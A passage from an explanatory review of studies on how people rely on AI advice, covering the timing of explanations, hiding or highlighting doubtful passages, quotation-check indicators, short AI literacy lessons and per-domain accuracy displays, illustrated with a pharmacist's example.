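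The comparison isn't quite fair. An explanation can change how much someone trusts the AI afterwards, so the moments of low trust in one group may involve different people and problems from those in the other. The comparison still suggests that timing matters, because explanations that appeared every time helped less and made doctors' decisions less accurate.

When people's trust was high, making them wait ten seconds between seeing the AI's advice and giving their final answer gave them time to think about the advice. This reduced mistakes about when to rely on the AI and improved accuracy. When trust was low, showing a message for ten seconds that the AI was thinking, before the advice appeared, made little difference.

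This method would be hard to apply in an ordinary assistant because the user's level of trust is unknown. The researchers tried to estimate trust from people's earlier interactions, but their best estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the trust people reported. The pharmacist could try the method herself by asking for reasons against an answer when she feels sure of it, but she would still have to judge those reasons.

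Explanations can also improve results without helping people tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people followed both right and wrong advice somewhat more, with no measurable difference between the two increases. Following advice more helps when it is usually right, but would harm the same users in a domain where it was usually wrong.

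### Hiding doubtful passages and marking quotations

A designer could remove doubtful passages instead of highlighting them. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared these approaches with 148 people, who read AI-written answers about people's lives and then answered questions. One group saw the original text, a second saw the doubtful parts highlighted, and a third saw the reliable parts highlighted. A fourth group saw gaps in place of the doubtful parts, and a fifth saw vaguer versions of them, such as "another country in the 1950s" instead of "Paris in 1950".

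Removing doubtful parts or making them vague led to higher trust than the other methods, and people thought the answers were just as good. The higher trust may be justified, because an answer is more accurate with its errors removed. But the experiment measured only trust and perceived quality, so it can't show whether people became better at telling right claims from wrong ones. Human reviewers had marked the doubtful facts, and software that did this automatically would miss some errors and hide some true facts. Hiding errors would also make the pharmacist's record look better and leave her with less evidence about where the assistant is weak.

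In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals wrote climate stories with an AI that quoted from research documents. In one of two 20-minute sessions, a green, yellow or red line under each quotation showed whether the quotation matched its source strongly, partially or weakly, and a click opened the source at the right place.

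Of the 1,340 quotations, 84 were marked yellow or red. The researchers looked up all 84 and found that 79 were wrong. They did not report a similar check of the quotations marked green.

Participants moved the pointer over citations and quotations about 21 times with the colours and three times without them. Much of that increase arose because plain quotations weren't interactive, so there was less to point at. But the colours did direct attention to the doubtful quotations. Participants pointed at each of these about three times on average, and at each green one less than once. They also opened more sources with the colours, though the difference could be chance, and their trust rose from 4.6 to 5.1 out of 7. The study didn't measure how many false quotations ended up in the stories, so it is unclear whether the colours improved people's decisions.

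Tools like this may help most by making checks cheaper. If a check cost the pharmacist 20 cents instead of 2 euros, even the trivial fact about a medicine would be worth checking, since she loses 30 cents on average by leaving it unchecked.

### Short lessons about AI

A short lesson on how AI works can make people more suspicious without making them better judges. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian high-school students eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Half of the answers were wrong. Beforehand, 19 students read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well, while the other 17 read only a general introduction.

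| Text | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 81% | 56% | 25 points |
| Lesson on limits and use | 63% | 49% | 14 points |

Students who read the lesson accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37 per cent of right answers, compared with 19 per cent in the other group, and that difference was statistically significant. If anything, the lesson made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the experiment had so few students that it could have missed a real reduction in over-reliance, and they spent an average of only 4.3 minutes reading the lesson.

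Rejecting a wrong answer often did little to help the students, because they then had to solve the puzzle themselves. Across both groups, they rejected 69 wrong answers but then found the right one in only 22 of those cases.

Asking people directly to be sceptical has not worked well either. TRR 318, a German research centre, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Encouraging people to distrust the AI didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

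Other lessons have had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that training improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments in which short texts reduced over-reliance. In one, by Chiang and Yin, the text warned people that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data. This warning showed them where to be careful, unlike a general warning that AI makes mistakes, which applies equally to every answer.

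### Showing accuracy by domain

Showing users the assistant's accuracy in each domain would give them that kind of information. Guo and colleagues suggest showing people who misjudge an AI's accuracy how it did on test questions. In the example with 100 disagreements, if the pharmacist saw only that the assistant was right in 60, she would do best to follow it every time and get 60 right. If she saw separate figures of 80 per cent for tenancies and 40 per cent for medicines, she would follow it on tenancies, keep her own answers on medicines, and reach the benchmark of 70.

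Direct trials of such displays with chat assistants are hard to find, and the displays might work less well there. People could ignore the figures, as they ignore many warnings, or the tests behind the figures could be easier than the users' own questions. The figures would also have to measure the assistant's accuracy when it and the user disagree. If the pharmacist saw that the assistant was right on 94 per cent of claims about medicines and 80 per cent about tenancies, she might follow it more on medicines, where her own answer is usually better. She can get the figures she needs from her log by counting, for each domain, how often the assistant was right when they disagreed.
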